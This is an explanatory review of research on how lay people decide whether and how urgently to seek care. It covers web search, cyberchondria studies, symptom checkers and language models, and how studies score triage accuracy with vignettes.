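# How lay people act on medical answers from chatbots compared with web search

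## The decision being studied and how it is scored

Self-triage is the decision a lay person, someone without medical training, makes about whether, where and how soon to seek care for their own or a relative's symptoms. Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Nurses usually do this when patients arrive at an emergency department, but patients do their own sorting earlier, usually at home. *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* (Kopka, Feufel and colleagues, 2022) describes self-triage as the first step in most episodes of care. For about two decades, the usual outside help was a web search. Now many people ask a chatbot, a conversational program built on a large language model, which is software that has learned to write replies from vast amounts of text. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information within the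 past year.

A person with symptoms has to judge what the cause might be and what to do about it. Researchers call the second judgment a disposition, meaning a level of care, anywhere from resting at home to calling an ambulance. People can get one judgment right and the other wrong. Someone may mistake a heart attack for a pulled muscle but still call an ambulance because the pain is so bad, or correctly suspect appendicitis but decide to wait until Monday. Most of the research focuses on the disposition, on the reasoning that a doctor will settle the diagnosis if the patient gets to one in time.

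### What each tool asks of the user

People using a search engine do nearly all the work themselves. They choose the search terms, pick which links to read, judge whether a page about headaches describes their own headache, and decide what to do based on what they read. Many results pages now begin with an AI search summary, a machine-written answer above the links, which somewhat reduces how much they need to read.

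A symptom checker is an app or website built for this one purpose. In every checker that *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy in symptom-based health checkers* examined, the user enters the main symptoms, answers a series of related questions, and receives possible causes and a disposition. The user needs to know very little about which details matter, since the questions bring them out. However, the user may not be able to enter a detail that no question covers.

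A chatbot accepts whatever the user types and replies in ordinary prose. In interviews for *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one participant contrasted a keyword search that returns fifty suggestions with a direct, personal answer that felt like talking to someone. But the user still has to choose what to mention and do part of the interpretation. Hua and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot only that they feel dizzy. The reply they reproduce contains self-care tips, a long list of signs that call for an emergency number and, at the end, some questions. The sensible next step was to ask the questions, because the right advice depends on what the user has disclosed so far. Someone who then mentions weakness on one side of the body needs emergency care at once, while a snack may be enough for someone who skipped lunch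 and already feels better. With this reply, a dizzy reader has to work out which part applies.

### Written cases and their reference answers

To score a decision, researchers need to know the right one. They seldom do with real illnesses, so most studies instead use vignettes, which are written case descriptions. Researchers can then test every participant and tool on the same cases.

The choice of vignettes affects the scores and can change which tool scores best. Clinicians wrote one much-reused set of 45, which dates from 2015, using sources that included medical textbooks. One of its cases describes a woman with chronic lung disease who has needed "increased use of rescue bronchodilator therapy", a phrase patients are unlikely to use about their own inhalers. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, instead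 sampled posts from an online forum where people describe new symptoms and ask doctors for advice. They corrected typing errors and standardised units but otherwise left the wording alone. They argue that clinicians filter the information in the vignettes they write, because they already know the diagnosis and include findings from examinations that a person at home has never had.

A vignette's reference answer is the disposition or diagnosis that doctors set as correct. Studies use different procedures to set it. For the forum posts, two licensed physicians rated each case independently and then discussed their disagreements. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors revised each scenario until they all thought the correct disposition was unambiguous. Four more doctors, who did not know the intended answer, then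 listed the conditions they would consider, and the combined list became the answer key for "what might this be". Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, recommend two separate panels and note that in some studies the researchers set the answers themselves.

If the doctors keep rewriting a case until nobody disagrees, they remove the ambiguity that presumably leads people to search in the first place. Kopka and Feufel also question whether correctness is the best outcome to measure in a task with so much uncertainty, or whether researchers should ask if the advice was safe and appropriate for that person.

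### Answer scales and guessing

Participants usually choose from a short list of dispositions. A common version has three levels:

- emergency: call an ambulance or go straight to the emergency department;
- see a doctor: the problem needs medical attention but does not threaten life;
- self-care: treat it yourself, with probably no need for a doctor.

Bean and colleagues used five levels of care based on the British health service. From least to most urgent, they are self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care (a professional should see the patient soon, but not in a hospital), the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance for patients who need treatment on the way to hospital.

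Someone who picks at random gets a third of the cases right on the three-level scale and a fifth on the five-level one, so scores on the two scales aren't directly comparable. A rough correction subtracts the guessing rate from the score and divides the result by 100 minus the guessing rate. A score of 60% on three levels gives (60 − 33.3) ÷ 66.7, or 0.40, and 52% on five levels gives (52 − 20) ÷ 80, also 0.40. So the two scores are about equally far above chance, although 60% looks clearly better. The correction is crude because people don't guess evenly. If 70 of 100 cases call for a doctor, a participant who answers "see a doctor" every time, without reading anything, scores 70%.

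*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* used an intermediate scale that separated seeing a doctor within a day from seeing one within a week. This scale has four levels, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. To compare studies, researchers often merge "within a day" into "see a doctor". A person who chose a routine appointment for a case that needed one within a day is then scored as right instead of wrong.

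### Two groups with the same score

Under-triage means choosing or advising less urgent care than the reference answer, and over-triage means choosing or advising more urgent care. Under-triage can delay treatment that a patient badly needs. Over-triage wastes money and time, and it fills emergency departments with people who could have stayed at home. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two errors.

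In an invented example, two groups use the three-level scale to judge the same 100 vignettes, of which 30 are emergencies, 40 are cases for a doctor and 30 are cases for self-care. Each group gets 60 right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Emergencies right, of 30 | 12 | 27 |
| See-a-doctor cases right, of 40 | 22 | 25 |
| Self-care cases right, of 30 | 26 | 8 |
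| Under-triage errors | 32 | 8 |
| Over-triage errors | 8 | 32 |

Group A failed to recognise 18 emergencies, while Group B missed three. But Group B sent 22 people to a doctor or hospital who needed neither, compared with four in Group A. Someone mainly worried about deaths would much prefer Group B's results, though someone running a crowded clinic might hesitate. The 60% figure does not show this difference.

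Other measures show the difference between the groups. *symptomcheckR*, a free software package for scoring such studies, calculates the "safety of advice", the share of answers at least as urgent as the reference answer, which is 68% for Group A and 92% for Group B. It also calculates the "inclination to overtriage", the share of all errors that were too cautious, which is 20% for Group A and 80% for Group B. Neither measure works well by itself, because a tool that answers "emergency" to everything scores 100% for safety, and a tool whose only error is too cautious has an inclination to overtriage of 100%.

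Scoring each level of urgency separately also helps. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the main outcome was the share of emergencies that a chatbot placed at any lower level. By that measure, Group A fails on 60% of emergencies and Group B on 10%. The study also measured absolute error, the number of steps an answer was off, and directed error, which includes whether the answer was too urgent or not urgent enough. A group that mistakes one emergency for self-care and one self-care case for an emergency has an average directed error of zero.

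In their 2022 analysis, Kopka and colleagues treated the three-level scale as two yes-or-no decisions: whether a case needs emergency care, and whether it needs professional care at all. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. Someone who sends an emergency to a family doctor next week correctly judges that it needs professional care but misses that it is an emergency, which is the more dangerous mistake.

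The mix of cases also affects accuracy. Suppose the two groups keep the same success rate at each level, but the 100 vignettes now include 5 emergencies, 45 cases for a doctor and 50 for self-care, which is perhaps closer to everyday life. Group A's accuracy rises to about 70% and Group B's falls to about 46%. Group A now looks far better even though it misses most emergencies and neither group's judgment has changed. Kopka and Feufel list unrealistic case mixes among the field's standing weaknesses.

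### The tool alone, the person alone, and the two together

Studies of medical advice tools measure three different things, and readers often take one for another.

When researchers test the tool alone, they enter the case themselves and score the answer. For chatbots this is the "model alone" condition: the program gets the whole vignette and no lay person takes part. Researchers may require the chatbot to pick one of a few fixed options (forced choice), or let it write freely and then code the reply. For *CARE-Bench*, Hua and colleagues had another language model do the coding. Such tests are cheap and can cover thousands of cases. They show whether the tool could give good advice to somebody who told it everything relevant. Kopka and Feufel call this "technical accuracy" and point out the hidden assumption that advice turns directly into action.

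Studies need to test people without the tool to determine whether it improves on what they would have done anyway. In some studies, these participants rely only on their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues instead told their control group, who did not get a chatbot, to use whatever they would normally use at home, including web search. Outperforming people who can use a search engine is harder than outperforming unaided people, and it is the relevant test in a society that already has search engines.

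In the condition that matters most here, a lay person consults the tool and then gives their own final answer. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) offer two terms for the outcome in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. "Human augmentation" means that the person with the tool does better than the person alone, and "human–AI synergy" means that the two together do better than either alone. If people get 50% right unaided, the tool gets 80%, and people using the tool get 60%, there is augmentation without synergy, and a headline about the 80% would badly misdescribe what users gain.

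Even when a trial tests people using a tool, a low score doesn't show why they did badly. The user may have left out a symptom, the tool may have given poor advice, or the user may have ignored good advice. Researchers have to read the conversations to find out, as Bean and colleagues did with a sample of theirs. Some trial designs capture only part of this process. In the 2025 trial by Kopka and colleagues, each participant gave a disposition, saw a ready-made screen of advice, and answered again. This design shows who changed their mind and in which direction, but not what happens when people have to describe the problem themselves, because the researchers had already done that.

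### What a written case leaves out

Vignettes are well justified because no one comes to harm, every group faces the same problem, and a reference answer exists. However, they measure a stated choice about someone else's symptoms, or imagined ones. *The Role of Type 2 Diabetes in Patient Symptom Attribution*, itself a vignette study, notes that the method captures intended rather than actual behaviour, and that readers do not feel the pain or worry as they would in life. In the 2025 trial, the whole task took about four minutes, and participants earned a bonus of six euro cents for a correct final answer.

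Fear is the largest omission, and researchers can't adjust for it afterwards because it can either prompt or delay a visit to the doctor. In interviews for *Exploring the feelings of Iranian women of reproductive age*, some women sought care because they feared the consequences of waiting, while others put it off because they feared tests or bad news. Cost is also missing. One person in *Illness anxiety disorder*, an interview study of people with health anxiety, had no job and did not want to pay for an appointment only to hear that everything was fine. That person would pay nothing to choose "see a doctor" in a hypothetical scenario. People may also give the answer that sounds responsible, a bias that *Factors related to out-of-hours help-seeking for acute health problems* acknowledges in its own survey.

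That survey's defence is that intentions largely determine whether people seek help. This is probably fair for a sore throat but less convincing for chest pain, when people are more afraid and the decision matters more. Part of the task is also already done in a vignette, because someone has noticed the symptoms, put them in order and written them down.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting actual patients, whose symptoms and worry are real. In *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, a Canadian study, patients at hospitals and primary care clinics used the symptom checker for their own complaints, and the researchers used the treating doctor's plan as the reference answer. But these patients had already decided to seek care, so this kind of study misses people who stayed at home, including any who needed care.

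## What web search did to people's decisions, up to 2021

Long before chatbots, doctors and officials worried that people who searched their symptoms online would mistake an ordinary ache for a frightening disease, become anxious and crowd clinics unnecessarily. *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* recounts that some governments ran "Don't Google It" advertising campaigns, including one in Belgium in 2014. Journalists coined the word cyberchondria, from "cyber" and "hypochondriasis", and researchers now mostly use it for repeated online health searching that increases worry. For years, studies measured worry far more often than they measured what people decided to do.

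### Escalation in search logs

*Cyberchondria*, an influential 2009 study by White and Horvitz at Microsoft's research division, defined the term as an unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms, brought on by search results and web pages. White and Horvitz counted an escalation when someone searched for one of twelve common symptoms, such as headache, and later in the same session searched for a serious illness linked to that symptom, such as a brain tumour, or added a word expressing grave concern. If the person instead moved on to a common explanation, such as caffeine withdrawal, they counted the session as a "non-escalation".

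The data covered 11 months of browsing by people who had installed a Microsoft browser toolbar and agreed to share their activity. Of these, 8,732 had searched for at least one of the symptoms, in 11,158 sessions. A program found escalation in 5.3% of the sessions, non-escalation in 7.4% and neither in the rest. These are undercounts, because the program recognised only the symptom-illness pairs on its list. White and Horvitz therefore read 250 of the "neither" sessions and extrapolated, which raised the estimates to 32.7% for escalation and 25.3% for non-escalation.

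The 32.7% figure uses a loose definition of escalation. In 17% of the hand-read sessions, the program had missed an escalation because the pair of symptom and illness wasn't on its list. But in another 8% the illness came before the symptom, and in 6% both appeared in a single query, so neither group shows a person moving from a mild concern to a serious one. Of these three groups, counting only the 17% gives an escalation rate of about 20%.

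Users who escalated did so on average a little over two minutes and two queries after searching for a symptom. Of the 700 users who escalated or settled on a common explanation, only 21 did both at different times, which suggests that some people are prone to escalate.

Search logs cannot show how people felt, and White and Horvitz acknowledged that some users may simply have been curious. They widened their definition to cover heightened interest in serious illness as well as anxiety about it. Another weakness is that the method treats only moves toward more serious illness as a problem. If someone with bleeding in the brain searched for "headache" and then "caffeine withdrawal", the search would count as a non-escalation. That error leads to under-triage, and it can't be detected from the logs because they don't record users' actual health.

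White and Horvitz's survey came closer to measuring actual decisions. They invited 5,000 randomly chosen Microsoft employees, and 515 who searched for health information completed it. About 38% had at some time become more anxious through searching. Just under 24% (122 people) believed that web content had led them to make an appointment they would otherwise not have made, and 73% of these said the appointment reassured them that their worries weren't justified. White and Horvitz concluded that only about one in four had a condition that warranted the visit. But the question was about reassurance, and a visit can be warranted even if it finds nothing serious. The respondents were also recalling past events, and as Microsoft employees with an average age of 36, they may not be typical of the public.

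### Why ranked pages can mislead

White and Horvitz also tried to explain why a search for a mild symptom so often turns up a grave illness. For each of three symptoms, they chose one serious cause and two common ones, and counted how often pages mentioning the symptom also mentioned each cause. They did this for a sample of 40 million web pages, the top ten results of a general search engine, and the top ten results of a specialised health site. The table shows each serious cause's share of the mentions.

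| Symptom and serious cause | Sample of the web | General search, top ten | Health site, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache: brain tumour | 3% | 26% | 0% |
| Muscle twitches: ALS, a fatal nerve disease | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest pain: heart attack | 15% | 37% | 10% |

In the United States, about one person in 10,000 develops a brain tumour in a given year, while headaches are extremely common. Even 3% therefore far overstates the risk to someone with a headache, and 26% overstates it much more. Users may read these shares as probabilities, although nobody designed them that way. In the survey, 78% of respondents had at least once treated the order of search results as a ranking by likelihood, and 24% did so often or always.

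Part of the explanation is that people write a great deal about rare, dangerous diseases and little about caffeine withdrawal. Readers who have just seen five pages about tumours tend to overestimate the chance of having one (availability bias) and to forget how rare tumours are (base-rate neglect). White and Horvitz also suggested, but did not test, a feedback loop. Search engines treat clicks as a sign that a page is useful, so if worried people click on alarming links, those links may rise in the rankings and attract more clicks.

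The table covers one search engine before 2010. Search companies have since added health panels with content from major medical centres and, more recently, AI summaries, so the 2009 figures don't show how far a modern results page would repeat the pattern.

### Worried people search more

In the following decade, psychologists mostly studied cyberchondria with questionnaires. *The relationships between health anxiety, online health information seeking, and cyberchondria* (McMullan, Berle and colleagues, 2018) pooled 20 studies with 7,373 participants. Health anxiety, meaning excessive worry about being or becoming ill, correlated with online health searching at r = 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two measures therefore shared about 12% of their variation (0.34 squared). Correlations in individual studies ranged from 0.07 to 0.55.

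The correlation between health anxiety and cyberchondria was much stronger, at 0.62. Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021) found almost the same value, 0.63, in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*. Some of this correlation comes from how cyberchondria is measured. The standard questionnaire asks people whether searching makes them worried or panicky, so a person who worries about health in general will score high on both scales. The distress part of the questionnaire had the strongest correlation with health anxiety (0.66).

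Neither number shows that searching makes people anxious. Anxiety may lead people to search, or a third factor may cause both. The obvious candidate is a real symptom, since someone with a new lump has reason to worry and to search. Schenkel and colleagues describe a survey of 992 adults that fits this explanation. Health anxiety and several related traits were associated with searching, but when the analysis included all of them along with bodily symptoms, only symptom severity still predicted who searched. Eighteen of the 20 studies that McMullan and colleagues pooled measured everything at a single moment, so they can't show whether anxiety or searching came first.

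Studies with stronger designs had mixed results. Schenkel and colleagues summarise one by te Poel and colleagues, who questioned the same people every two months. Among 4,564 people with ordinary levels of health anxiety, a rise in searching predicted a later rise in anxiety, and a rise in anxiety predicted more searching. Among 751 people with pathological levels, neither predicted the other. This doesn't fit the popular belief that searching and anxiety feed each other in hypochondriacs, but very anxious people may have had little room to get worse, or the effect may occur over hours rather than months.

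In a laboratory experiment by Singh and Brown, also described by Schenkel and colleagues, about 60% of participants escalated at least once. Among the highly anxious participants who did, anxiety rose in 55% of cases, stayed the same in 28% and fell in 17%. But participants chose their own searches, so those who escalated may already have differed from those who didn't. In another experiment, 52 students read either medical pages with catastrophic explanations of bodily sensations or pages about general wellness. The medical pages made students more afraid of their own anxiety symptoms only if they coped badly with uncertainty. Because the researchers picked the pages, the experiment doesn't show how often an ordinary search leads to such alarming material.

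In one survey cited by Schenkel and colleagues, 41% of respondents said that their health anxiety fell after online searches, and 31% said that it rose. The average for such a group would show little change, even though most people's anxiety had changed.

Research in this area has progressed little since then. *Cyberchondria, Health Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* (2026) again measured everything at one point in time, and *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* (2026) still relies on the 0.63 figure.

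### Five thousand people, before and after a search

In March 2021, David Levine and Ateev Mehrotra, two general internists at Harvard, published the experiment that did most to shift opinion. They asked 5,000 US adults to judge a case, search the internet, and judge it again. A survey company recruited the participants in April 2019 to match the national population by age, sex and region.

Levine and Mehrotra wrote 48 case vignettes, each under 50 words and at or below a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 or 12). Twelve were emergencies, twelve needed a doctor within a day, twelve needed one within a week and twelve needed only self-care. They set the reference answers, then tested the cases on 21 primary care physicians. Without looking anything up, the physicians matched the reference answer 91% of the time on how urgently care was needed and 96% of the time on diagnosis.

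Each participant received one vignette at random and imagined it was happening to a close family member. They chose one of the four dispositions, listed the three causes they thought most likely, and rated on five-point scales how anxious they would be and how confident they were in their answers. Then they searched the internet however they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered the same questions again. A diagnosis counted as right if any of the three causes was correct.

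| | Diagnosis | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the search | 49.8% | 74.5% |
| Right after the search | 54.0% | 74.1% |
| People who went from wrong to right | 478 | 311 |
| People who went from right to wrong | 268 | 329 |

Web search made people slightly better at naming the illness, raising accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose at every level of urgency, and the largest gain, 6.4 points, was for cases that needed a doctor within a week. Triage, or judging how urgently a case needs care, did not improve at any level. The 95% confidence interval for the change in triage, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 0.6, so the study was large enough to rule out an average benefit of one point.

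The bottom rows of the table show how the two results came about. When a search changed whether someone's diagnosis was right, the change was for the better almost two-thirds of the time. For triage, it was for the better about half the time. Search altered about 13% of people's decisions about care, but the good and bad changes roughly cancelled out.

The other 87% kept their triage decision, which Levine and Mehrotra call anchoring. They suggest that people may search for support for what they already think. That may be so, but the 87% figure overstates how firmly people held to their decisions. For the main analysis, they merged "emergency" with "within a day", and "within a week" with "self-care", because the physicians had not fully agreed on which cases were emergencies and which could wait until later that day. A participant who switched from a same-day appointment to calling 911 after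 reading about heart attacks online would therefore count as unchanged.

Merging the four levels into two also affects the headline figure. Guessing would score 50%, so 74.5% is only about halfway from chance to a perfect score. Before searching, participants got 87% of emergencies right on this measure, which Levine and Mehrotra found reassuring. But the measure also counted as right those who would have tried to get a relative with a heart attack to a doctor within a day instead of calling an ambulance. The results for the exact four-level scale are in a supplement to the published article.

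People were better at judging urgency than at naming causes, especially in emergencies. Before searching, they named the correct cause in only 40% of emergencies but judged the urgency correctly in 87%. For self-care cases, the figures were 67% and 69%. This supports the view that patients often recognise that something is badly wrong without knowing what it is.

Anxiety averaged 3.3 out of 5 both before and after the search, and confidence stayed at 3.8. Participants took the cases seriously to some extent, since their anxiety was higher for emergencies (3.9) than for self-care cases (2.6). Some people may still have become more worried and others less, leaving the average unchanged. The study also didn't single out people with high health anxiety, the main subject of the cyberchondria literature.

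After adjustment for other characteristics, women were 9.4 percentage points more likely than men to get the diagnosis right and 4.5 points more likely to get the triage right. People in poor health did 16 points better on diagnosis than those in excellent health. Levine and Mehrotra put this down to experience of illness and health care, but people with recent hospital admissions did worse, which doesn't fit that explanation well. Education made no significant difference.

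The main gap in the design is that no group answered twice without searching, so some of the gain in diagnosis could have come from rereading the case. This matters less for triage, which did not improve, but rereading could in principle have hidden an opposite effect of searching.

### Patients who searched before seeing a doctor

Cocco, Zordan and colleagues (2018, *Dr Google in the ED*) surveyed 400 adults at two Melbourne emergency departments in 2017. Of these, 34.8% had searched online for the problem that brought them in, typically running three searches and reading for about 20 minutes. Most of these searches took place more than a day before the visit, when people could still decide whether to go. Among patients under 30, 58% had searched, compared with 14% of those aged 60 or over.

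The patients mostly thought that searching had helped them deal with the doctor. Among the 196 who regularly searched for health information, 77% had scores showing a net benefit to the consultation, and 81% agreed that searching let them ask better-informed questions, but 40% agreed that it made them worried or anxious. 91% had never or rarely changed a treatment plan because of something they read. The researchers wrote the scale themselves, did not formally validate it, and did not ask the doctors whether the consultations had gone better.

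The diseases people searched for often didn't match their diagnoses. McCarthy, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *What Did You Google?*, collected the search terms of patients at a US emergency department, where about a quarter had searched before arriving. Of the 69 who had looked up a named disease, 29% left with that diagnosis, 48% with a different one and 23% with only a description of the symptom, such as "chest pain". Patients who left without the diagnosis they had looked up may still have been right to come, because it is useful to have a doctor rule out a heart attack, but the study did not assess whether the visits were necessary.

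In *A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching*, Martin, Quaye and colleagues (2019) recruited 300 people with new, less urgent symptoms in the waiting rooms of two Baltimore emergency departments. They randomly assigned a third to search Google with its special health features, a third to search Google without them, and a third not to search. All the patients then listed the three diagnoses they thought most likely, and the researchers compared these with the clinician's. At least two of the three matched for 27.0% of those who searched with the health features, 28.3% of those who searched without them and 23.8% of those who didn't search, differences well within chance. Searching didn't increase anxiety, and patients in all groups rated their relationship with the clinician about equally well.

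Several features of the trial made an effect hard to find. Nearly half the patients had already searched at home, including half of the group that was not supposed to search. The median waiting-room search lasted under four minutes. Google's health panel appeared for "chest pain" but not for "my chest has been hurting for 2 weeks", which is closer to how people describe their symptoms. Google later fixed this. The second anxiety rating came after the consultation, so it reflects the clinician's reassurance as well as the search. Only 13 of the 300 patients mentioned anything they had found online, which makes the trial a weak test of what searching does to a consultation. Some of the researchers worked for Google.

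Like the Canadian symptom-checker study, all of these missed people who searched and then stayed at home. Older studies did little to fill this gap. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a 2017 systematic review, found that most studies of symptom searching had not checked whether participants later received a diagnosis.

### Search as a baseline by 2021

By spring 2021, some clinicians were reconsidering their advice against searching in light of the Harvard experiment, according to *Time to embrace Dr. Google?* (Duong, 2021), a news article in the Canadian Medical Association's journal. Levine and Mehrotra were more cautious, describing the benefits as minimal even though they thought fears of harm might be unfounded. They suggested that tools built specifically for diagnosis and triage might do better.

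The more favourable view of search rested largely on one experiment with imaginary cases and a few studies of emergency department patients. That view was reasonable for the average person, because searching seemed to help slightly with diagnosis and do no detectable harm to triage. The evidence for people with high health anxiety was weaker and less reassuring. Nobody had shown that search changed how quickly seriously ill people reached care.

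Later studies have confirmed that searching before a visit is common, but their estimates vary widely. *eHealth literacy in emergency care*, a 2026 scoping review, found that between 15% and 63% of patients had searched before going to an emergency department, depending on the study. Researchers have since begun to study anxiety in chatbot users as well.

The 2021 result also matters for trials that let control groups use a search engine, like the one by Bean and colleagues. In the 2019 data, people who had searched did slightly better than unaided people on diagnosis and no better on triage. If that still holds, a chatbot that only matches web search on triage does not improve on people's own judgment. It may not hold, because the 2019 participants had no AI search summaries.

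## Symptom checkers, 2015 to 2026

Levine and Mehrotra suggested that tools built for diagnosis and triage might help people more than a search engine does. Companies and health services had offered these symptom checkers for years, and Mehrotra had helped test 23 of them in 2015. Researchers spent most of the following decade scoring symptom checkers on written cases, and only a few studies looked at what people did with the advice.

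### From questions to a disposition

A session with a symptom checker usually has four steps, which *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction* (Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, 2025) describes for Ada, an app made by the Berlin company Ada Health. The user enters their age, sex, medical history and as many symptoms as they like. The app then asks yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions for about six to eight minutes. It compares the answers with a stored library of diseases and symptoms. Finally, it lists one to five possible causes and rates how urgently the user needs care. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) calls another tool, Buoy, a chatbot, although it predates ChatGPT. Buoy gives up to three causes, each with its own level of care.

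Symptom checkers differ most in how they turn users' answers into advice. Some follow fixed rules, like a flow chart. If a user reports chest pain, the next question may be whether it spreads to the arm or jaw, and if the answer is yes, the program may instruct them to call an ambulance. These programs don't need to identify the disease. The National Health Service (NHS) in England runs a free public checker of this type, NHS 111 online, which uses the same question system as the staff on its 111 telephone line.

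Ada instead estimates probabilities with a Bayesian network, a model of which diseases cause which symptoms and how often. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 people with a cough have pneumonia, and that 8 of those 10 have a fever, as do 198 of the other 990. Of the 206 people with both a cough and a fever, 8 have pneumonia, so a user who reports a fever as well as a cough has about a 4% probability of pneumonia, up from 1%. Each further answer changes the probabilities again. The calculation starts from how common each illness is, which the search results in White and Horvitz's study distorted.

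A symptom checker's advice on where and when to seek care depends on how harmful each possible cause would be if missed, as well as how probable it is. Pneumonia at 4% would rank well below a cold, but the designers may still want the app to recommend seeing a doctor that day, because a missed pneumonia does more harm than a wasted appointment. Developers choose how small a risk should trigger a visit, and they have mostly chosen cautiously. *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (2025) describes the usual design as favouring sensitivity over specificity, meaning it accepts many false alarms to miss few emergencies.

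Outsiders can rarely inspect these choices. Ada Health calls its algorithm artificial intelligence but has not published the details. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024) tested eight checkers on heart attack cases. One checker asked roughly 43 questions per case. All eight checkers' terms of use stated that the tools were not designed to provide medical diagnosis, advice or treatment.

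### The 2015 audit

Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015) ran the first large test in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They tested 23 free English-language checkers on 45 vignettes, a much-reused textbook set in which 15 cases called for emergency care, 15 for a doctor and 15 for self-care. Someone outside the research team typed in the cases.

The symptom checkers listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of tests and in their top 20 in 58%. They gave the right triage advice in 57% of tests, about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Triage accuracy fell as cases became less urgent, from 80% for emergencies to 55% for cases needing a doctor and 33% for self-care cases. The best checker gave the right triage advice in 78% of tests and the worst in 33%.

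The scores cover only the cases that produced an answer. According to Jonah Comstock's news report on the audit, 15 of the 23 checkers gave triage advice, which should have yielded 675 results (15 × 45). Semigran and colleagues had 532, presumably because some checkers did not cover some complaints and so gave no advice on them.

Medical Xpress (2015) reported that the checkers were roughly as accurate as telephone triage lines and better than general internet searching. The audit tested only the checkers, so both comparisons depend on figures from other studies. The same team compared the checkers directly with doctors on 43 of the vignettes. The doctors put the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, against 34% for the checkers (Chambers et al., 2019, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*).

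Chambers and colleagues found eight studies of diagnostic accuracy, and almost all rated the checkers as poor. The exception was at a student health centre, where the tool's classification agreed closely with the clinician's diagnosis for 59 students, all of whom had gone on to get treatment there. Wallace and colleagues (2022) reviewed ten studies in *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*. They considered the large differences between tools a safety hazard and called for a trial to show that people using checkers decide no worse than they do now. Neither review covered how well people decide without help.

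### Comparing checkers, language models and lay people

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) added the missing baseline in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. In July 2024 they searched three databases for studies of self-triage accuracy published since 2010 and found 3,019 records. They report screening 1,549 studies, but a figure caption gives 1,470. The two numbers add up to 3,019, so one of them is probably the count of duplicates. Of the 19 studies they included, 14 tested symptom checkers, four tested lay people and four tested large language models, with some covering more than one group.

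The table gives the range of overall accuracy and the average accuracy at three levels of urgency. It leaves out an intermediate "urgent" level that few studies used.

| | Symptom checkers | Language models | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, lowest to highest | 11.5–90.0% | 57.8–76.0% | 47.3–62.4% |
| Emergencies | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| See a doctor, not urgent | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
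| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The three ranges in the top row overlap, but they measure different kinds of spread. The range for symptom checkers runs from the worst product to the best. The range for lay people covers group averages, because no study reported individual scores. Some people in those groups must have scored much higher than 62% and others much lower than 47%. The language models were a few closely related programs, mostly versions of GPT, so they would be expected to score alike.

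Differences in method widen the range for checkers further. Symptomate scored 11.5% in one study and 77.8% in another. The first study used six levels of urgency, so random guessing would score about 17%. A checker can fall below that if it is regularly one level too cautious, or if cases it doesn't cover count as wrong. Doctorlink, which scored 90.0%, appears in only one study, *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* (2021), by Ceney, Tolond and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company Methods Analytics. A non-clinical researcher entered 50 vignettes into each system. Developers sponsored some of the 19 studies, and the reviewers advise caution about the scores of individual products.

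The test cases matter at least as much as the scales. Most of the studies used invented cases with clear-cut symptoms, written by medical professionals. Only five of the 19 used real patients or patients' own descriptions, and some of those took place in emergency departments, which see few self-care cases that a checker could misjudge. Kopka and colleagues rated 17 of the 19 as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect.

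The mix of cases can move language models from last place to first. If a test contains equal numbers of the three kinds of case in the table, the averages give language models 57%, lay people 58% and checkers 62%. If 70% of cases need a doctor and the other two kinds make up 15% each, the models score 77%, because they nearly always recommend a doctor, while checkers score 66% and lay people 65%. This calculation is crude because the averages come from different studies, but the models' two scores are close to the ends of the range that the review reports for them.

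The review concluded against either recommending or discouraging these tools in general. One reason is that checkers vary. NHS 111 online averaged 66% across several studies, while some products did worse than the average lay person. The other is that a tool's usefulness depends on which decision a person needs help with. Lay people already recognise emergencies about as well as the tools do, but they are much worse at telling when they need no care. The language models were no use for that decision because they almost never suggested staying at home, though some checkers were better at it.

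Kopka and colleagues also pointed out that none of the 19 studies compared people using a checker with people using other help, such as a phone line or web search. A user's mistakes and a tool's mistakes might compound each other, or the user might notice when the advice is wrong. A randomized comparison of Ada with ChatGPT has since tested this. The review's conclusion seems fair for the checkers but is out of date for language models, because its literature search ended in mid-2024 and newer models have replaced all those it covered.

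There is even less evidence on safety with real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026) found only four studies, all of rule-based or decision-tree tools.

### Following the advice, or not

*Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom* reports a 2025 survey of 634 people, most of whom had used NHS 111. Of those asked how often they followed the recommendations, 28% said always, 60% said most of the time and 12% said rarely.

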